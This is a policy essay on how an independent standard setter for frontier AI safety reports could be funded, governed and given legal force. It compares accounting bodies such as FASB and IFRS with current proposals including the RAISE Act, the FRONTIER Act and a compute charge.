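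FASB's standards also bound companies that disliked them, because the SEC recognised them. The Authority's standards would be voluntary, according to *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a report in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the founders had not set out any enforcement powers. When companies tried to take control of FASB's agenda in 1996, Arthur Levitt could threaten to withdraw the SEC's recognition, but no official could make that threat to the Authority's founders.

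One advantage of having no government supervisor is that the SEC could not hold up the Authority's budget to gain a say in appointments, and Congress could not use an agency's review to attack one of its standards. The founders also have a reason to choose leaders whom outsiders respect, because a body without legal power depends on its reputation. They could still write strict conflict-of-interest rules and give outsiders control of the board, but they would be free to change those rules later.

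### The case for industry money

The argument for letting developers pay is first that few people can test a frontier model properly, and AI companies pay those people very well. Google wanted FARO to offer market-rate salaries and to obtain security clearances for its staff so that they could work with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. Some critics of industry funding accept the point about expertise. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in a Council on Foreign Relations article, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, that the relevant skills are increasingly concentrated in the private sector. Two of the three had been senior AI officials in the federal government.

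Supporters also think a private body could move faster than a government agency. Hassabis suggested updating the tests every quarter at first and dropping those that became outdated as models improved. The third argument is that developers can afford the expensive computing power needed for large-scale testing, so taxpayers wouldn't have to pay for it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who rarely agree, all praised Hassabis's plan.

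These are good reasons to pay staff well and charge developers for it, but not to let developers decide how much to pay or whether to pay at all. FASB employs former finance executives and auditors with money that companies have been required to pay since 2003. The cost argument also depends heavily on the expense of testing. Like FASB, a body that only decided what belongs in a safety report would not need to run a laboratory or buy large amounts of computing power.

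Given the accounting record, the claim about speed is the hardest to accept. FASB was a private body with expert staff when a congressman complained that it had spent 26 years considering when companies should record revenue. Agency review of a private body's rules would add more delay, which the Authority would avoid by giving up the power to make binding rules.

### Objections from competitors and outside experts

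The sharpest attack came from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with the leading American labs. He accused those labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post on September 13 he wrote that AI needed guardrails, and that the dispute was over who wrote them, who could take part and whose interests they protected.

Cohere competes with these companies, so it has its own interest in the answer. "Cartel" is also a strong word for their plan, since nothing in the reports suggests the companies meant to fix prices or divide up customers. But Gomez identified a real problem with membership. The Authority would write the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier models. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, according to 李, but the standards could apply to them later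 if their models became capable enough. A young company would therefore have to start following its rivals' rules at about the time it became a serious competitor.

Small developers might also find the rules more expensive to follow, relative to their size, than the founders would. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which answers much of this objection for start-ups and universities but less of it for a company just above the threshold. FASB's compulsory fee addresses a similar problem by charging companies according to their market value, but it only divides the board's costs among them, and each company still pays for its own compliance.

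Nguyen and colleagues called a FINRA-like body a potentially reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, but thought its funding could ruin it. They compared it to credit-rating agencies, which charge borrowers for rating how likely they are to repay their debts. That arrangement damaged public trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis.

A borrower that expects a poor rating from one credit rating agency can try another, so agencies have a reason to be lenient. A developer choosing its own auditor under Google's plan could shop around in the same way, but it could not do so with a single standards body that every developer had to use. The danger there is closer to the one FASB faced before 2002, when a few large contributors could have cut their funding together.

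Nguyen and colleagues proposed splitting the work into three parts, each with its own organisation and funding. No money from AI companies would go towards the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies could instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an existing engineering group such as MLCommons. Evaluation would be the third part.

This rule is stricter than the one American accounting follows, and FASB would fail it because its fee comes from the companies that use its standards. The dispute over FASB's tax standard suggests that a compulsory fee can still remove much of a payer's influence. But FASB's fee is spread over thousands of issuers, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A fee on so few companies would give each a much stronger reason to fight it in court or in Congress.

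In their view, access matters as much as money. Developers currently let outsiders examine a model at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. On these terms, an evaluator can see only what the developer chooses to show it, whoever funds the evaluator. FASB rarely has this problem because it doesn't inspect companies, and anyone can read the accounts that follow its standards. A body that wrote rules for safety reports would need some access, though, because it would struggle to decide what developers should disclose without knowing what they measure.

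They also worried about the board's composition. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but public members can have conflicts of interest too, and these may change over time. They also did not expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo to accept an industry-funded American body as an authority on international standards. Google had hoped that other countries would automatically accept models FARO had verified.

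Other critics worried about what industry would leave out. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google was also helping to define what counts as an AI problem. FARO would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while Google wanted existing law, with some amendments, to cover most harms from everyday AI. There is a case for that division, because the harms are different. But it lets whoever sets the scope of a safety report decide what companies can omit, and in accounting, companies have tried hardest to influence that decision.

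Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommended that G7 leaders accept an offer AI executives had made them, provided that governments and civil society helped write the standards and someone could enforce them. The Standards Authority, as its founders had described it by the end of September, would not have met the enforcement condition.

### Public alternatives

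U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte's draft *FRONTIER Act*, dated July 22, 2026, would keep standard setting inside the government. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and would review them at least once a year. A developer would have to publish a framework if, over three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

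That developer would also hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was following its framework. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. For the very largest developers, a licensed private verifier would also assess whether their safeguards were adequate. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it would have to report where its money came from.

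These provisions deal more with the people who check developers than with the official who writes the rules. If the under secretary relied solely on yearly appropriations, legislators would have a great deal of control over the budget and developers would have none. A rider like the one aimed at FASB in 2025 could then cut off the standard setter's funding directly, rather than through the SEC. The president could also replace the officials in charge.

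*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also gives a federal regulator the final say over standards. Developers would contribute their knowledge, but ARI says that "input is different from authorship". The regulator could not lower the level of safety required by earlier standards. Developers would also file quarterly reports, modelled on those that issuers file with the SEC, on how far AI was automating their own research.

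ARI proposes that government examiners do all the checking of developers at first. If enough qualified private verifiers emerged, each developer would choose one for each type of risk, and the government would eventually assign a second. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. The regulator would also limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from any one developer. These rules would make it harder for a developer to reward a lenient verifier. The limit would be difficult to set when only a few developers are large enough to need verifying, and ARI accepts that it would have to depend on the size of the market.

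The blueprint is less specific about how the regulator would be funded. It calls for "dedicated funding" for government examiners but names no source. The system would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Legislators would therefore have to consider whether it had worked, and developers would have until then to persuade them that it had failed.

The most recent proposal came from a stock exchange. On December 1, 2026, Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) announced standards that would require an annual independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. The announcement's summary does not mention funding. If the examinations worked like financial audits, each company would hire and pay its own examiner, and the objection about credit-rating agencies would apply here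 too.

An exchange can already make companies comply by refusing to list their shares, and the SEC already supervises exchanges. A listing rule could therefore take effect without a new law or a new regulator. But it would apply only to companies that wanted to list on that exchange, and a developer that disliked the rule could list on another.

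## How an AI reporting standard setter could be funded and overseen without depending on AI companies

FASB's 2024 fee came from 8,706 issuers, which paid an average of about $4,900 each. A similar fee on frontier developers would fall on a few companies, and the largest might owe more than a third of the total. Much of FASB's protection comes from the number of companies that pay, so an AI standard setter could be less protected even if Congress copied the wording of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

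### A fee with four payers

Suppose a body that writes rules for safety reports needs $50 million a year, and four developers fund it in proportion to their size. The companies and figures are invented. The last column shows each developer's bill if Developer A stops paying and the other three cover its share.

| Developer | Share | Bill | Bill without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $20 million | None |
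| B | 30% | $15 million | $25 million |
| C | 20% | $10 million | $16.7 million |
| D | 10% | $5 million | $8.3 million |
| Total | 100% | $50 million | $50 million |

If payment is voluntary and A leaves, the body loses $20 million, or 40 percent of its budget. The others could make up the difference, but each would have to pay two-thirds more, and B would then supply half of the money and have more influence than A had. If the others refuse, the body has to dismiss a large part of its staff. By contrast, the largest payer of FASB's first fee owed about 2.5 percent of it. The same share of $50 million is $1.25 million, which a standard setter could save by leaving a few jobs unfilled.

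If payment is a legal duty, A still owes $20 million even if it dislikes a rule. The standard setter should get the money eventually, but A could withhold it while a lawsuit went through the courts. A reserve equal to one year's budget would cover A's missing payments for two and a half years. FASB's trustees feared a similar lawsuit in 2003, but no single company could have withheld much.

A legal duty to pay also leaves A with a good reason to lobby against the fee, because A would save $20 million a year if Congress repealed it. The average company that pays for FASB would save less from the repeal of its own fee than a lobbying trip to Washington would cost.

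A developer probably wouldn't go to court over the cost alone. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) puts the yearly capital spending of top AI companies at between $19 billion and $100 billion. A's bill would be between 0.02 and 0.1 percent of that. A developer that did sue would more likely be objecting to what the standard setter required it to publish.

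The number of payers could also shrink even if no company refused to pay. Many laws and proposals define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many of these thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier. If A fell below the threshold, the other three would pay the higher bills in the last column. Ball proposes regulating companies rather than individual models, which would make the list of payers more stable.

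### What $50 million would buy

Thomas uses roughly $1 million a year as a benchmark for what a good AI engineer costs. At that rate, fifty engineers would use the whole $50 million, leaving nothing for lawyers, offices or the board. FASB's 2026 fee of about $29.2 million would pay for about 29 engineers.

But Thomas is describing a body that tests models as well as writing rules. A body that only decides what belongs in a safety report would need some people who understand testing, and others to draft rules and run consultations. Fifteen experts at $1 million each and 35 other employees at $250,000 each would cost about $24 million, though these salaries and staff numbers are guesses. A smaller budget wouldn't change A's 40 percent share, but the money would be easier to find elsewhere.

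### Who could cut off each source of money

The table compares the main ways to raise $50 million a year by who could stop the money. The amounts are rough illustrations.

| Source | Who could threaten it | What $50 million would take |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary payments by developers | Any large developer | $20 million from the largest of four payers |
| Compulsory fee on developers | Congress, the courts and the agency that reviews the fee | The same, with a legal duty to pay |
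| Charge on compute providers | Congress, the courts and the supervising agency | 0.01% of $500 billion in spending on computing |
| Compulsory fee on listed companies | Congress, the courts and the agency that reviews the fee | About $5,700 from each of 8,706 issuers |
| Appropriations | Congress and the president, every year | A small item in a large spending bill |
| Philanthropy | A few donors | More than five times what charities gave the IFRS Foundation in 2025 |
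| Endowment | Nobody, once the money has arrived | $1 billion, earning 5% a year |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Its largest contributors | 0.05% of $100 billion in capital spending |

A fee on listed companies would come closest to FASB's position, since no company would pay enough to gain influence. It would also separate those who pay from those who follow the rules, as GASB's fee on brokers does. But brokers trade the bonds that GASB's standards help to price. A supermarket chain charged for AI safety reporting standards would have more reason to object, and thousands of such companies could complain to Congress.

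It would be fairer to charge the people who use the reports, but they are harder to identify. Insurers could become an important group of users. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers carry liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital when they judged how safe a developer was. The proposal is about checking developers rather than writing reporting rules, but insurers would need safety reports they could compare, and a small charge on premiums could help pay for the body that decided what the reports must contain. Insurers would generally want developers to disclose more, so they would be safer funders than the developers.

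If government appropriations funded the standard setter, it would not depend on AI developers, but politicians could easily neglect it. In 2023 President Biden ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop guidance for evaluating AI. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) notes that the order came without funding. The next president rescinded the order.

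Philanthropy already pays for some of this work. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, started a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier developers. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), its funders include the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and a company that works on AI insurance. Current and former employees of frontier developers, but no executives, have also donated. These employees may want stricter oversight, as Brundage suggests, but many probably also have a financial interest in a developer. Koivula and Tlaie think charitable money is too unpredictable and too limited to support outside assessment on a large scale. It might be enough to start a standard setter, though, and it helped start the ISSB.

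An endowment gives the most protection once someone has paid for it. If the four developers in the example together contributed $1 billion in the same proportions, A would pay $400 million once and could not take it back. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, which draws on the body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, recommends that oversight bodies for AI companies have irrevocable funding and that their members serve fixed, staggered terms.

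Getting the endowment would be difficult, because a developer could bargain over the board's members and powers before it paid. The income could also fall behind AI experts' salaries. If the investments lost a fifth of their value, the same 5 percent return would bring in only $40 million. A board that never has to ask for money could also work slowly without losing its funding, so someone would still need the power to replace its members.

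### A charge on computing power

Thomas wants to charge compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power AI models run on. They would pass the charge on to their customers, including companies that run foreign or openly released models on American hardware. A developer would pay its share through its supplier's prices, so it could not withhold the money without giving up computing power it needed.

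The body would set its own budget, and a supervising agency would approve it. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum for the charge, as percentages of spending on computing. Thomas gives no figures, but if that spending were $500 billion a year and the limits were 0.008 and 0.012 percent, the charge would raise between $40 million and $60 million a year.

A minimum fee would keep the standard setter's supervisor from cutting its funding too far. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has no such minimum to limit how far the SEC can cut the PCAOB's fee. A maximum would help defend the fee in court, because even the dissenting justices in the Universal Service Fund case thought a cap might make such a charge lawful.

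But a charge set as a percentage can stop matching what the work costs. If spending on computing doubled, the minimum charge would rise to $80 million whether or not the standard setter had more to do. FASB's fee doesn't have this problem because it is set by dividing a budget among the payers. A law could combine the two approaches by setting the minimum in dollars and adjusting it for inflation.

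The charge would also make the standard setter less independent of developers than it first appears, because there are few large compute providers and their interests overlap with those of developers. Google sells computing power and also trains frontier models, while Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in developers. These companies would have to pay the charge, but could lobby against it for the same reasons as A. Congress would also have to decide whether to charge for computing power that a company supplies to itself. If it did not, a developer with its own data centres could avoid much of the cost.

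### A pooled fund for assessors

Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in July 2025 to pay the outside organisations that test developers' models. Many of these organisations are small, and losing one client could put them out of business. Developers would pay into the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, so a developer could no longer reward a lenient assessor with another contract.

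Under one proposal, each developer might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. This is an estimated $10 million to $50 million, which the proposal compares to what an S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit. The Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund, and charities could add money. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide which assessors qualified and approve their methods. Assessors would have to rotate after a set period with one developer.

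The plan separates each assessor from the company it examines, but the fund would still depend on a few large contributors that the plan does not require to pay. If they disliked the fund's choice of methods, they could stop contributing together, and all the assessors would lose their income at once.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge, because a company's contribution would depend partly on its accounting. A developer that builds data centres has a lot of capital spending, while one that rents computing power may report most of the same cost as an operating expense. A company with many other businesses would also have to decide which of its buildings and chips to count as AI.

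A similar fund could pay for a standard setter, and it would involve fewer decisions about who receives the money. It would still need a law requiring developers to contribute.

### New York makes developers pay

New York has passed such a law, although it funds a state office instead of a private body. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a substantial rewrite in March 2026, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewrite takes effect on January 1, 2027.

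The payment rules apply to "large frontier developers". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were.

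The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) contains the funding clause, under which the state's Department of Financial Services charges large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the law, including indirect costs. The clause doesn't specify how the shares are calculated. If four developers split the cost equally, each would pay 25 percent, but shares based on revenue could be closer to those in the example with Developer A.

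If a developer doesn't pay on time, the office can hold a hearing and order it to pay an amount equal to what it owes. The law's penalty of $1,000 a day applies only to missing or false disclosures. More seriously, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share. New York can therefore rely on developers' need to do business in the state, much as FASB can rely on companies' need for a clean audit opinion.

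The New York Department of Financial Services normally raises money this way. Its entire budget comes from assessments on the businesses it regulates, with nothing from the state's General Fund. But it regulates more than 3,000 financial institutions, and the AI law covers far fewer companies.

The new office is still small and has not yet shown that it can collect money. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November it had opened registration for developers, according to EconoTimes (2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

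The law limits the influence of the developers who fund the office fairly well, because they have no seats on it and no say over its budget. The office isn't independent of politicians, though, because it reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints. The federal government is another threat. DWT notes that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and thinks New York's could be a prime target. A developer that disliked the assessment could support that effort instead of refusing to pay.

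### Trustees and board members

Even a well-designed charge doesn't settle who spends the money. In accounting, trustees separate the board from those who pay for it, but this protects the board only if the payers don't choose the trustees, and FASB's sponsoring organisations once did choose them.

Thomas proposes a single board, with no separate trustees, on which independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA, his model, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Governors on his board would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Member developers would elect the industry governors, although each founding developer might have its own seat at first. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes giving every member firm a permanent seat. Thomas thinks that would make the board too large, and that elections would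 make it harder for one company to push through rules that suited it.

Thomas's method of choosing independent governors gives industry more power than its share of seats suggests. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose a candidate, who would need the support of most independent governors and most industry governors. The supervisor could veto the choice. On a board with seven independent and five industry governors, three industry votes could block any independent candidate. Thomas wants governors whom both sides respect, which is reasonable for a body that punishes its members, but in a body that writes reporting rules, his method would let developers keep out anyone they expected to ask for too much.

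The FAF's current arrangement is safer on this point, because its trustees make the final choice of their successors and of FASB's members. But a self-selecting group can become closed, and somebody has to choose its first members. The selection committee that Thomas suggests for his first independent governors would include people from industry, civil society, politics and the supervising agency. A similar committee could choose the first trustees of a standard setter. Industry should have a minority of the committee's seats, because with a majority it would choose the trustees, who then choose their successors and the standard setter's members.

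FASB's conflict-of-interest rules would be difficult to apply to AI experts. A finalist for a FASB seat can sell shares in a listed company, but Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their equity until later. A former employee of a private developer might therefore join the board with most of their wealth tied to a company that had to follow the board's rules. Recusal wouldn't help much, because nearly every reporting rule would affect that company. The standard setter could require new members to give up such shares or to delay joining until they could sell them, but it would lose some good candidates.

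Money and staff are also of limited use without information. Nguyen and colleagues want agreements with developers to combine several years of funding with access to models, including those used only internally, so that a developer can't quietly withdraw either. If funding were compulsory, the law would have to guarantee access separately, including to the results of tests that developers ran but left out of their reports.

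### Gadinis's case for the accounting model

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) makes the most direct case for copying accounting. Like Thomas, he starts from the *Slaughter* ruling, after which a new AI agency would answer to the White House.

Gadinis argues that developers have already built much of what a regulator would ask for. They publish safety frameworks and documents about each model's weaknesses, and they let some outsiders test models before release. But they can't provide independent confirmation that they followed their own procedures. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to restrain its chief executive, and Gadinis thinks the board's failure shows why a company's structure is not enough. He wants a written standard for frontier developers, with auditors to check whether each developer met it.

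Gadinis then describes how international accounting changed from a "club" run by the profession into a full-time board. He writes that this separated the board from the industry that paid for it. That is only partly true, because accounting firms were still contributing in 2025. The reform changed how members were employed long before anyone found secure funding.

The regulators on the Monitoring Board can veto appointments of trustees, but not of IASB members. They can also review the budget and refer issues to the IASB. Gadinis is wrong that in 2009 they took "a veto over who sits on the board and nothing else", but he is right that they can't veto a standard.

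The error matters to anyone copying the model. A regulator with a veto over the people who write the rules could reject a candidate because of how they were likely to vote. It is harder to influence votes through the trustees, who have no vote on standards and may serve for years before they appoint someone to a particular seat.

### A monitoring board for AI

A single agency that recognised an AI standard setter could protect it from developers, as the SEC protected FASB in 1996. But the agency could also delay the standard setter's fee to get something it wanted, as the SEC did in 2007, and the president can now probably replace the agency's leaders. Several authorities acting together would be less exposed to one country's politics.

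Such a board would need members with power over developers, as the IFRS Monitoring Board's members have over companies that file accounts. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York will soon do the same. Representatives of all three could approve the trustees of a common standard setter and let developers use the same report in all three jurisdictions. Nobody has proposed exactly this, but Nguyen and colleagues come close. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, though within the new organisation rather than on a board overseeing it.

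A joint board would have trouble raising money. The IFRS Foundation's experience suggests that governments will help oversee a body while leaving other governments to fund it. New York can charge developers for its own office, but its law doesn't provide for payments to an international foundation. The federal government might also object to American states sharing oversight with European officials, or override the state laws that gave the states a reason to take part.

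### An audit standards board

In 2024, Manheim and colleagues proposed a different kind of body, an AI Audit Standards Board, to keep rules for auditing AI up to date. They argue that publishing more standards can do harm, because the standards conflict and soon become outdated. ChatGPT, for example, went through several underlying models and gained the ability to work with images in about a year. A permanent board could give guidance as new problems came up, which they note FASB does routinely.

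They also distinguish an audit from a requirement. A financial audit that finds a company owes more than it owns has still worked, even though the company may be insolvent. An AI audit could similarly establish whether a developer trained a model on copyrighted books and leave lawmakers to decide whether it should have. A safety reporting standard could require developers to disclose whether they had tested for a danger without setting a level of danger that they must not exceed. A body with such a narrow job would have less power for a company to capture or a court to strike down.

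Manheim and colleagues say much less about independence. They warn that industry could keep control of standards through groups like the Frontier Model Forum, and they want regulators and the public to take part. But they describe a board of people who build auditing systems and perform audits, and auditors may depend on AI developers for work. In 1973, American accounting gave up a standards board drawn entirely from the profession. The proposal also has no funding plan, so the board could end up with almost any of the arrangements above.

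### The five levers

Each proposal protects only some of the five levers. The table compares the proposals, using the IFRS Foundation to represent the model that Gadinis describes.

| | Thomas | AI Assessment Fund | New York's office | IFRS model | Audit Standards Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Compute charge with legal limits | Developers can leave | Developers must pay | Contributors can refuse | No plan |
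| Appointments | Industry can block independent candidates | An independent nonprofit is in charge | State officials | Regulators approve trustees | People who do audits |
| Agenda | Supervisor can demand a rule | Fund approves test methods | State law and the office | Board decides | Board decides |
| Recognition | Federal law | None | State law | Each country decides | Regulators may adopt its work |
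| Overturning a rule | Supervisor can edit it | Developers can ignore it | Legislature, courts or federal law | Each country can reject it | Regulators can ignore it |

Thomas's proposal protects funding best but gives the supervisor a lot of power over the agenda. If the body failed to produce a rule by a legal deadline, the supervisor could write its own. Thomas has good reason to allow this, because an industry body might otherwise write only the minimum. To prevent abuse, the supervisor could act only on subjects within the body's remit and would have to ask for public comments and give reasons. Either side could also go to court. FASB has fewer protections of this kind when the SEC refers an issue to it.

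The Assessment Fund and the Audit Standards Board would have the most freedom from government, but mainly because no government would have to use their work. New York's office has the strongest legal position but the least independence from elected officials. The IFRS model keeps regulators out of decisions about the content of standards, but requires asking for money every year.

### Recognition without an SEC

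Independent funding and oversight matter little if developers can ignore the standards, and AI has no equivalent of the SEC to make them binding. According to Gadinis's history, the SEC could insist on changes to the international board only because it controlled access to the American market. Nobody currently has comparable power over frontier developers as a group.

Congress could create a regulator that does for an AI standard setter what the SEC does for FASB. The FRONTIER Act would require all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The bill would put an under secretary of commerce in charge, and that official could fill the SEC's role if Congress added a power to recognise the standard setter's rules.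 The bill went to committee in July 2026 and was still there in September, according to the U.S. House of Representatives.

New York's law already lets its office recognise federal laws, regulations or guidance on reporting safety incidents that it finds at least as strict as the state's own rules. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule, and breaking it counts as breaking New York's law. The office must withdraw recognition if the federal rule no longer qualifies. This is close to how the SEC recognises FASB, but it covers only federal rules on incident reports. The legislature could extend it to a private body's rules for safety reports.

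The federal government could also use its purchasing to encourage developers to follow a standard setter's guidelines. Thomas suggests that developers could form a preliminary version of the body he proposes under the Defense Production Act, which would protect them from antitrust claims. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would approve the body's guidelines, and agencies would buy AI only from developers that followed them. This could start without a new law, but that also means the next president could stop it. A developer with few government customers might also see little reason to follow the guidelines.

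Legal protection is another way to give companies a reason to comply. Under Ball's plan, a developer that voluntarily met a private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over what its customers did with its models. Connecticut has created a pilot in which certification would help a developer in court without fully shielding it, according to LawAI. Ball wants several private bodies to compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Even so, competing rules for safety reports would make the reports harder to compare and give developers a reason to pick the least demanding rules.

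Customers might enforce a standard without government help. Manheim and colleagues note that companies often write private technical standards into their contracts, and Brundage expects some large businesses to demand audits before they buy AI. A bank could refuse to buy a model whose safety report didn't meet the standard. The bank would probably care most about whether the model was reliable and secure and much less about whether the developer had tested it for help with biological weapons.
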